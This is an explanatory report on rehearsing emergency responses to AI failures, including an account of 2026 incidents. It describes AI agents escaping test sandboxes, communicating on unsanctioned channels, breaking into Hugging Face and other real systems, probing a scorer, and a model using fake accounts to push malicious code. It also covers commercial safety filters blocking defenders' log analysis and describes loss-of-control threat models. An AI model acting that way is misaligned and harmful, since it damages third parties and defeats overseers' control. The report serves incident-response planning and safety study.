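# Emergency exercises for AI failures whose causes cannot be foreseen

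## What an emergency exercise is and why AI failures are hard to rehearse

An emergency exercise is a planned rehearsal of the response to an emergency. The people who would handle a real emergency talk through or carry out their response to an imagined one, while others watch and take notes. Hospitals, fire services, airports and nuclear power stations hold exercises to train their staff and to find mistakes in their plans before a real emergency. A company that develops or runs AI systems can do the same. It might rehearse cutting off a system that had begun to damage customers' data, including who could give the order and whom staff would have to call.

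An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, harm or a breach of its limits. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might delete records it was not supposed to touch while tidying a company's file storage. That is an incident even if staff restore the records within the hour. It becomes an *emergency* only when someone with authority declares it serious enough to set off a planned response, so even a dangerous incident may be declared an emergency late or not at all. The *failure path* is the chain of events from a first fault to harm. Here it might run from an ambiguous instruction, through a permission that an administrator set too widely, to the deletion.

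*Loss of control* is the most serious case, and specialists have not settled on a definition. Here it means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a proposed framework for responding to such events, uses the stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. Under that definition, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher prefers it because it limits the subject to catastrophes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people may give up control passively or lose it because AI systems actively undermine the measures that keep those systems in check.

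Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this last possibility. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found such scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended that institutions keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. The Singapore document likewise reports evidence of component abilities, but none that current systems can cause full loss of control. The dispute matters less for exercises, because a theft or an ordinary software fault can also require staff to revoke a system's access quickly and know which regulator to call at night.

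### Kinds of exercise

Exercise manuals distinguish discussion exercises from those in which people act. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants hear a scenario (an invented emergency) and talk through together what they would do. The World Health Organization's *Simulation Exercise Manual* (WHO, 2017) notes that tabletop exercises are the only type it covers that does not require an existing response plan. They are therefore a natural starting point for AI, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing models of incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

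A tabletop exercise is cheap and puts no real system at risk. The leader can skip from the first alarm to the third day in a sentence. People from different organisations learn who holds which powers, and may discover, for instance, that two departments each expected the other to inform the regulator. But they do not learn whether the actions they describe are possible. A participant who answers "we would revoke the model's credentials", meaning the digital keys it uses to reach other computers, has tested neither the keys nor the colleague authorised to cancel them.

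The company needs a *drill* for that, in which staff practise one specific operation for real, such as revoking a test system's access while somebody times them. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, requires clear procedures and trained staff to be in place first, so a drill is of little use to an organisation that has not yet decided on a procedure. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the US government's general manual for exercises, lists immediate feedback, a narrow focus and "performance in isolation" among the features of a drill. This isolation limits what a drill can show, since a team may be able to revoke access within four minutes of the order and still lose a day in a real emergency because nobody gives the order.

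A *functional exercise*, or command-post exercise, tests how managers and coordinators give orders. They work in real time through a changing scenario, using the locations and equipment they would use in a real emergency, but planners usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. At an AI company, the head of security might have to decide from partial reports whether to shut down a service that customers pay for, then negotiate by phone with a colleague playing the cloud provider. This would realistically test the decision and the negotiation, but not whether the engineers could carry out the shutdown.

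In a *full-scale exercise*, staff at every level of several organisations make decisions and move real people and resources, under conditions as close to a real event as planners can safely make them. It takes more money and preparation than any other type of exercise. AI failures are harder still to rehearse this way, because switching off a service people depend on would itself do harm. Planners would probably have to build a copy of the service and rehearse on that, which would be less realistic.

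*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes two exercises that health services in Manchester, England, held a week apart in March 2017. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 participants, mostly commanders, discussed how they would divide about 400 imaginary casualties among hospitals under a new plan. Exercise Socrates ran in real time and combined a command-post exercise with a drill. Ambulance services used the new plan to send 187 simulated casualties to suitable hospitals, and the hospitals practised sorting and treating them as the information arrived. The paper cites earlier work in which practice under this kind of pressure revealed errors that discussion had missed, but it reports little firm evidence, before its own study, about how exercises affect the response to real incidents.

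### Roles, injects and the report

Larger exercises usually have four roles. *Planners* decide what the exercise is for and write the scenario, which they keep from the players. *Controllers* run the exercise by releasing information, monitoring the pace and prompting anyone who has stalled. *Evaluators* observe and compare what people did with the exercise's objectives. *Players*, such as engineers and press officers, do their own jobs. Where staff are short, one person can be both controller and evaluator. WHO insists that the purpose is to test processes and procedures, never the individual responders, who should have been trained beforehand.

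Controllers move the story along with *injects*, which are information or events that they introduce to participants. An inject in an AI exercise could be an email from a worried customer, a page of computer logs, or a call from a colleague posing as a journalist. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, planners list each inject on a timeline with the action they expect from the players, and keep "contingency injects" in reserve in case the players don't take that action. For example, if nobody notices the suspicious logs, a controller can have a simulated colleague phone and ask about them. The planners also write down the ground truth, the details of the scenario that must stay the same throughout, so that controllers don't give players contradictory facts.

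All of this requires the planners to decide the cause in advance, even if the players don't know it, and to have some idea of what a good response would be. Even ingenious planners therefore can't give the players a failure path that nobody has imagined.

Players and exercise staff usually meet briefly as soon as play ends, while memories are fresh. The evaluators then draft the *after-action report*, which describes what the exercise showed and what the organisation must fix. A useful report traces each problem to its cause and lists corrections, each with a person responsible and a deadline. Organisations write the same kind of report after real incidents, and planners use reports from both when they design the next exercise.

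### Three ways a failure path can be unknown

In fields with a long record of accidents, planners can base their scenarios on past cases, but AI has a short record and the technology keeps changing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for frontier systems. What such a system can do depends on its context, the wording of users' requests, the tools it can use and the other software around it. They add that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Tests before release also often fail to predict how a system behaves in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

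A failure path might be unknown for three different reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that nobody has imagined it. Any published example is one that somebody has since thought of, but Gruetzemacher describes one that a planner could miss. Many AI systems working side by side begin to coordinate without being designed to, compete for resources such as energy or cash in financial markets, and use them up before people can step in. A company that had only tested its agents one at a time would have had little reason to include this in a scenario, and would have rehearsed switching off a single misbehaving agent. Lists of scenarios help only somewhat. *AI Security Priorities* proposes exercises on model theft, attacks through manipulated inputs and tampering with training, all causes that specialists already recognise.

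In other cases, people have imagined how a failure could happen but cannot recognise it in time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a fictional scenario to examine how the US government would cope with a loss of control. In the scenario, a company's AI assistant is generally helpful and gives reassuring answers, but it occasionally takes a step towards deceiving someone or breaking into a computer, with no apparent motive. The evaluators are looking for deception, but they believe they would be unable to tell if the assistant were lying or planning to deceive them later.

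The pace of an AI failure makes it harder to recognize, and specialists differ on what that pace would be. Gruetzemacher thinks some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual course as more likely, in which AI models acquire influence across social life, the economy and decision-making. Each could be right about different events. The harm from a fast event may be complete before anyone decides to declare an emergency, and in a slow one no single day looks different enough from the day before to prompt that decision. Exercises reproduce this difficulty poorly because participants already know there will be an emergency.

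Finally, planners may understand the path for one model and find that it has changed with the next. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. In the story by Wasil and colleagues, the older generation of the system speeds up the company's research two- or threefold. The newer one speeds it up about tenfold and can also discover unknown flaws in the software that confines it. If the staff had drilled on the older model and learned to contain it with that software, the drill would have been sound at the time, but its result might have been worthless a few months later.

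### Why a fire drill is easier

Fire changes much less from year to year than AI does, and a fire drill is simple. People hear the alarm, leave by the nearest exit, gather at an agreed place and wait while someone counts them. They do not need to know whether the fire began in the wiring or the kitchen, because the answer would hardly change what they do. The drill can be this simple because the same alarm works for nearly every fire, leaving takes only a few minutes, and everyone can go back to work if the alarm was false. The fire also does not adapt to the evacuation, and investigators can look for the cause afterwards.

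AI emergencies meet these conditions only in part. The nearest equivalent to leaving the building is cutting off the system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that a company can revoke or restrict access to the model causing an emergency, as companies have already done in less serious incidents. Firms that supply the computing hardware can also suspend its use if a model is spreading by itself. But there may be no dependable alarm, a shutdown may hurt people who rely on the service, and the right way to shut the system down may still depend on the cause.

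For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For a system that works to undermine human control, he recommends measures that people authorise and escalate step by step, because such a system may adapt to each measure and leave dormant copies of itself on other machines. He acknowledges that the two cases can overlap. If he is right, responders who do not know the cause may not be able to choose confidently between these approaches.

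Much of the response does not depend on that choice. Whatever has gone wrong, someone has to declare the emergency, and staff have to reach one another and save the records that investigators will need. Repairing the fault and judging when a restart is safe both require some understanding of what happened. Deciding which access to cut, and how widely, lies somewhere in between. The practical question for anyone planning an AI exercise is which parts of a response people can rehearse without knowing the cause, and how much those parts would help in a real emergency.

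## How AI companies responded to real incidents in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents got out of the environments in which companies were testing or training them and reached other organisations' computers. These incidents were unrehearsed tests of how the companies respond to failures. Each time, someone had to detect the problem, decide that it mattered, stop it and notify the people affected, and any of these steps could be slow. A company can respond quickly even if its own badly built test environment caused the failure.

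Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to present their conduct favorably. The most detailed record is of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, AI agents try to find and use weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet access. They found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, and used that service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's systems using login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

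Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

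| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | On-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the package service. They take it offline and open a security incident | Security leaders, who do not grasp the importance of the message board |
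| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests, and agents regain internet access within about a day | No staff, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face, by the end of the attack or soon after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Both companies, each with part of the story |
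| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | The public |

### Where the July response lost time

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than seven weeks before the company began to stop the runs. One team noticed the message board in late May, and on-call staff traced the June alert. Together they had much of the information the company needed, but it had not reached the leaders with the authority to act on it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know what the message board was or why it mattered.

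Automatic monitoring might have shortened this delay. OpenAI already had software that read many of its models' written reasoning and flagged worrying behaviour, but it did not run on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to detect such behaviour.

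The clearest missed opportunity was the on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but ExploitGym tests models on hacking, so the staff could easily have taken an alert about agents probing a network as a sign that the test was working as intended. A similar alert about an agent doing somebody's accounts would probably have alarmed them more.

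However, stopping the run that day might not have prevented the break-in. On 5 and 6 July, responders did much of what a good plan would require. They took the damaged service offline, preserved its storage for investigators, revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, the service's developer. The AI company restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way out. The main model behind the attack had also been in training while the earlier message board existed, and clearing the board did not remove whatever the model had learned there. Restarting the tests arguably did more damage than the earlier decision to continue the run. Staff had repaired a fault without asking whether the agents would look for another, and a rule based on the number of failed safeguards might have prevented the restart.

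The decision came faster on 19 July, but about five and a half hours still passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, some of which gave access to the company's security monitoring tool, and took over the computer running the package service. OpenAI gives the times of these events but does not say what responders did between them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay came from understanding the alert, getting permission or working out how to stop the runs.

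OpenAI took longer still to find every copy of the model. It reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The company has since begun building tools to halt tests across the organisation by type of task or agent, which suggests its responders had no quick way to do this in July.

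OpenAI notified others fairly promptly once it understood its own role. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the link, and the public a day later. But it found the link partly by luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI does not say in its report whether anyone there considered then that its own agents might be responsible, even though responders had found an administrator-level break-in on its own network less than two weeks before.

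### How Hugging Face responded without knowing the cause

Hugging Face was the victim, and it began with less information than OpenAI. On 16 July, the company acknowledged that it did not know which AI model had powered the attack, but it had already closed the weaknesses that let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. None of these actions required it to know who had sent the agents or why.

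Hugging Face credits AI-assisted analysis of its security data with detecting the intrusion. Its announcement does not give the hour of detection, but the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would page somebody within minutes on any day. It was presumably not confident that this had happened during the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical account, according to which investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July.

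To analyze so many actions, Hugging Face's staff first turned to leading commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours and estimated that it would normally have taken days. They advised other defenders to choose and check such a model before an emergency.

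### What remains disputed or unpublished

The account of why the agents attacked changed over the following weeks. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) said the models were going to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. After that, they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had not earned properly. OpenAI's August account includes this concern about the scorer but still treats the search for solutions as a main driver. The agents' motive matters for preventing a repeat, but knowing it would have changed little in the first hours, when responders had to cut off access and revoke credentials either way.

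Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable examination of its response. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, but their terms excluded OpenAI's investigation process and its plans for fixing the problems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged making some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. The evidence about the agents' behavior is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how staff responded.

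OpenAI does not say who received the May report or what the on-call staff considered in June. It concluded in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should" in a blog post published the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not released the instructions it gave the agents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

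### A faster alert and a slow stop in September

Under OpenAI's August reforms, responders to the most severe alerts were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert was false. Less than four weeks later, on 20 September, another agent got past its network restrictions.

This agent was in training and had to identify the author of a blog post using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and asked a public chatbot questions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report on OpenAI's account, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a human reviewer began to examine it three minutes later. But staff did not stop the run for about two and a half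 hours. Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima* explains that an automatic stop should have ended the run much sooner but did not trigger.

The new monitoring cut detection time from weeks before July to minutes. Mediafax's report suggests that people then misread some of what the monitoring found. In some cases an agent had reached the outside world, but reviewers concluded that it had not because it failed to get the information it was searching for. OpenAI also found that its monitoring had not always given such events the severity the company expected. It is unclear whether the September alert counted as severe enough for the 30-minute rule, which depended on somebody first classifying the alert correctly.

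The harm was small, but OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, whereas between 5 and 7 July it had repaired the known fault and carried on. *OpenAI暂停工具调用训练* (吕, 2026) reports that the public learned of the September incident on 25 September.

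### One vendor's mistake and four separate disclosures

Companies often hire outside firms to test their models, so an incident may begin on a system that the model's developer does not run. Irregular, a firm that builds hacking tests for AI developers, supplied exercises in which models had to break into fictional companies. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the models could reach the real internet, although Anthropic had told them they could not.

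Hamit (2026) describes the tests in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In one test, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 took that company's credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The security systems of the public package registry, whose operators had no part in the test, removed it after about an hour. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

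The earliest of these events dated from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. It found suspicious records, halted its hacking tests on 23 July, and discovered all three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Almost all of the delay came before anyone thought to check the records, which had been available for months, for such incidents. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

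Anthropic described the cause as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The false information the models had received about where they were supports that view. But Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was probably real and carried on, whereas the third model stopped. The faulty setup explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they behaved differently once they did.

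Irregular later traced its customers' incidents to the same fault in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, found that Irregular had told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July. The companies disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Some delay is reasonable, because a company should confirm what happened and warn the victims before it makes an incident public. But seven weeks is a long time to leave other users of outside testers unaware that they might need to check their own records. SC Media's commentary proposes that testing contracts give customers the right to learn whether their past tests used a setup later found to be faulty.

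OpenAI's own search through past activity led to further late notifications. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal while researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI identified the event on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. Most of the delay was in detection, but notification took another month. The authorities found that the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another case, in which agents used a wiki page to communicate. OpenAI did not disclose it while dealing with Hugging Face. The company was preparing a framework for disclosing such incidents.

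### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and some of the model's safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The Institute reported in October that it had found no resulting harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

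XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute both investigated the model's behaviour. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer Claude models did better. The newer models could be better trained, or they could recognise more often that they were in a test. If they were recognising the test, good behaviour in a replay is weak evidence of good behaviour in a real emergency. The Institute also replayed the scenario after telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person, and the model did not attack less often.

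A more ordinary cause may have been a lack of explicit rules on how agents could use the internet, which OpenAI reports in an account of outside tests of its models was the case in a test at the Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two unsanctioned actions in that test. In one, it used an access token, a kind of digital key, that another company's agent had left in public view. The organisation running each test and the one supplying the model shared responsibility for it, and neither could give a full account until they had exchanged information.

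By October, three months after the Mythos 5 test, specialists with access to the model and the records still had not agreed on why newer versions behaved better. Responders could not have waited for that answer. They needed to know who could end the run and how to reach a software developer who was unknowingly part of the test.

### What an exercise could have exposed

OpenAI was revising an existing plan for AI safety incidents in August, but its report does not state whether staff had ever rehearsed it. A fairly cheap exercise could find several of the weaknesses above. Planners could give a junior researcher the observation from late May and measure how long it took to reach someone able to halt the run. The exercise would have to include the researcher, because a discussion among senior managers usually starts with them already knowing the facts, and in this case the facts never reached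 them.

Planners could also write an alert that stays ambiguous no matter how long players study it. If players kept investigating while the simulated agents kept acting, that would show that the company has no default for cases of doubt. The June decision depended on such a default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now provides one. An exercise before September could have tested whether reviewers would classify an alert in a way that triggered the rule.

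Drills could have exposed two problems that a tabletop exercise would have missed. If staff had tried to halt every run of ExploitGym, or every copy of one model, on an ordinary day, they would probably have discovered how slow this was and which copies they had missed. A harmless test event could have shown whether the automatic stop was connected to the alarm.

Exercises often end when the players contain the problem, but the most damaging choice in July may have come afterwards, when OpenAI restarted its tests. If controllers had continued an exercise to that point, they could have asked who was entitled to approve a restart and what evidence that person needed. They could also have had a colleague play the security team at an outside company like Hugging Face, holding half of the evidence. The players would have encountered Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models only if they had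 worked on realistic attack logs, because the filters would have let an invented summary through.

No exercise was likely to reveal the unknown flaws in the package service. The early signs are also easy to overrate in hindsight. Companies running hacking tests presumably see many alarming alerts that lead nowhere, and OpenAI has not published how many it received in June. A team that stopped every run at the first odd sign might lose much of its research and soon start ignoring alerts. Any rule for responding to alerts also has to work when they are false, so planners would need to include some false alarms in their exercises.

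## AI emergency exercises held so far and what the rules require

Researchers and governments have held many exercises about AI emergencies since 2024. Nearly all the publicly described exercises were discussions, and most lasted only a few hours. Players usually took the roles of senior officials, but the response to the 2026 incidents depended heavily on researchers, on-call engineers and alert reviewers. The published results therefore mostly describe what people would want in a crisis, with very little about what they could do.

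### Government exercises with companies

On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together* lists Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants. The group worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the scenario reflected threats the agency was already seeing.

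Romans told CyberScoop that CISA wanted to agree on a vocabulary with AI companies that were new to working with it, and to introduce them to firms it already knew. CISA also learned from the exercise whom to contact in industry about an AI incident, which matters because a company attacked at a weekend needs a name and a phone number early on. Such contacts would have helped less in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch but neither had yet worked out that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

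CISA planned a playbook, a guide to how companies and government should work together during an AI security incident. It tested a draft in a later tabletop exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. The web page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* now offers scenarios from the series that other organisers can reuse. Most of the later public exercises only asked participants what a plan should contain, which is a less demanding use of a tabletop exercise than testing a draft on the people who would have to follow it.

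Romans described two kinds of incident: an attack on an AI system, or a threat to a system that AI had created. The break-in at Hugging Face fits neither well, because the attackers were AI agents and their developer had not intended the attack. Planners in 2024 had little reason to choose such a scenario, and any exercise based on current threats can miss new kinds of incident in the same way.

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary and recommends that governments immediately start assessing the most challenging possibilities. This kind of exercise helps a government decide what to worry about, but participants don't practise a response.

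Governments do not have to announce their exercises, so the public record probably understates what they do. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. It found particularly clear gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents, and cross-border exercises and information exchange. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference cautions against treating its sample as a ranking.

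*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) recommends regular tabletop simulations in China for AI companies, government agencies and suppliers of computing power, which can suspend the hardware a model runs on.

### Exercises by policy groups in Washington

On 30 January 2025, people from public safety agencies, federal agencies and national associations met at an operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, for a tabletop exercise on how AI could disrupt the emergency services. The organiser, the Center for AI Policy, describes the event in *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025). After presentations on where AI was heading, participants discussed problems that existing AI tools could cause, from slower responses to long shutdowns of whole systems, and ways AI could damage public trust in the people who answer emergency calls.

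The Center's director called the discussions a wake-up call and concluded that the threat was growing faster than preparations for it. The Center campaigned for stricter AI policy, so it had a reason to reach that conclusion, and its announcement does not list the gaps the players found. The exercise does have an advantage over most later ones, because its players came from the kinds of agency that would have to respond and discussed their own work instead of playing cabinet members.

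The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a crisis simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, then hints that China might have discovered artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Teams played foreign governments and US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. They had to judge incomplete information and choose a proportionate response as the scenario changed.

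The planners left it unclear whether the company had lost control of anything. Players in such a scenario cannot wait for the diagnosis, as they can when they expect the organisers to reveal it. Peter Huang, who took part, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that writing one to cover every possible scenario seemed impossible. He is probably right about a manual with a chapter for each cause, but one limited to the parts of a response that do not depend on the cause would need far fewer chapters. The Institute published the organisers' impressions and Huang's remark, but not what the teams decided.

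### RAND's series of crisis games

RAND, a US research institute, has run the largest documented series of AI emergency exercises, which it calls "Day After" exercises. According to RAND researcher Rich Girven, it had run 52 games on nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 per game. The website of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

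*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation, usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions and discuss what to recommend, and then the expert returns with news, usually bad, from later in the crisis. At the end, the players look back on their earlier choices. Analysts then search the notes for the judgements that the players' decisions depended on and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

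Some scenarios involve emergencies in which AI itself does not fail. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers games in which China stirs up anger about AI in the United States, and the campaign escalates into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart quickly enough to act, and worried that state and local officials would face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* deals with a slower emergency, in which AI displaces workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems can cope. Because no single moment in that crisis would trigger an alarm, RAND recommends that governments authorise emergency payments in advance and release them once job losses pass a set level.

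*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes games about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players most wanted better disease surveillance and earlier warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

The Cyber Surprise games come closest to the problem of an unknown cause. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about them, describes a scenario in which the United States is losing its secret access to Chinese networks because a Chinese AI system is repairing their weaknesses. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan. The Chinese state might be responsible, but its AI might also have slipped out of its operators' control, or somebody else might be exploiting the confusion. The players never found out which it was, but many still argued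 for aggressive action, such as sabotaging the Chinese system before the United States lost its remaining access.

Leaders facing an undiagnosed AI failure may settle on a likely culprit and act against it, because waiting also seems dangerous. The evidence for this is limited, since people in a two-hour game can recommend sabotage without living with the consequences, and real officials might be more careful.

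| RAND scenario | Games | Dates | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | RAND analysts, outside experts, some former senior security officials |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Former federal officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers |
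| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Former officials, business and civil-society leaders, policy researchers |

These figures cannot be added together, because RAND's reports overlap. One RAND report draws on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026 and sets out what players thought they would need if technical control, economic stability and public legitimacy all failed. Its five scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Remote Control, but also Business and Civil Society, which the table already contains. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games between October 2025 and February 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six further games that had less to do with emergency response. In these, China starts a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company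 then announces that it has built AGI. Players wanted the government to be able to check such an announcement for itself.

### What players lacked when AI agents attacked

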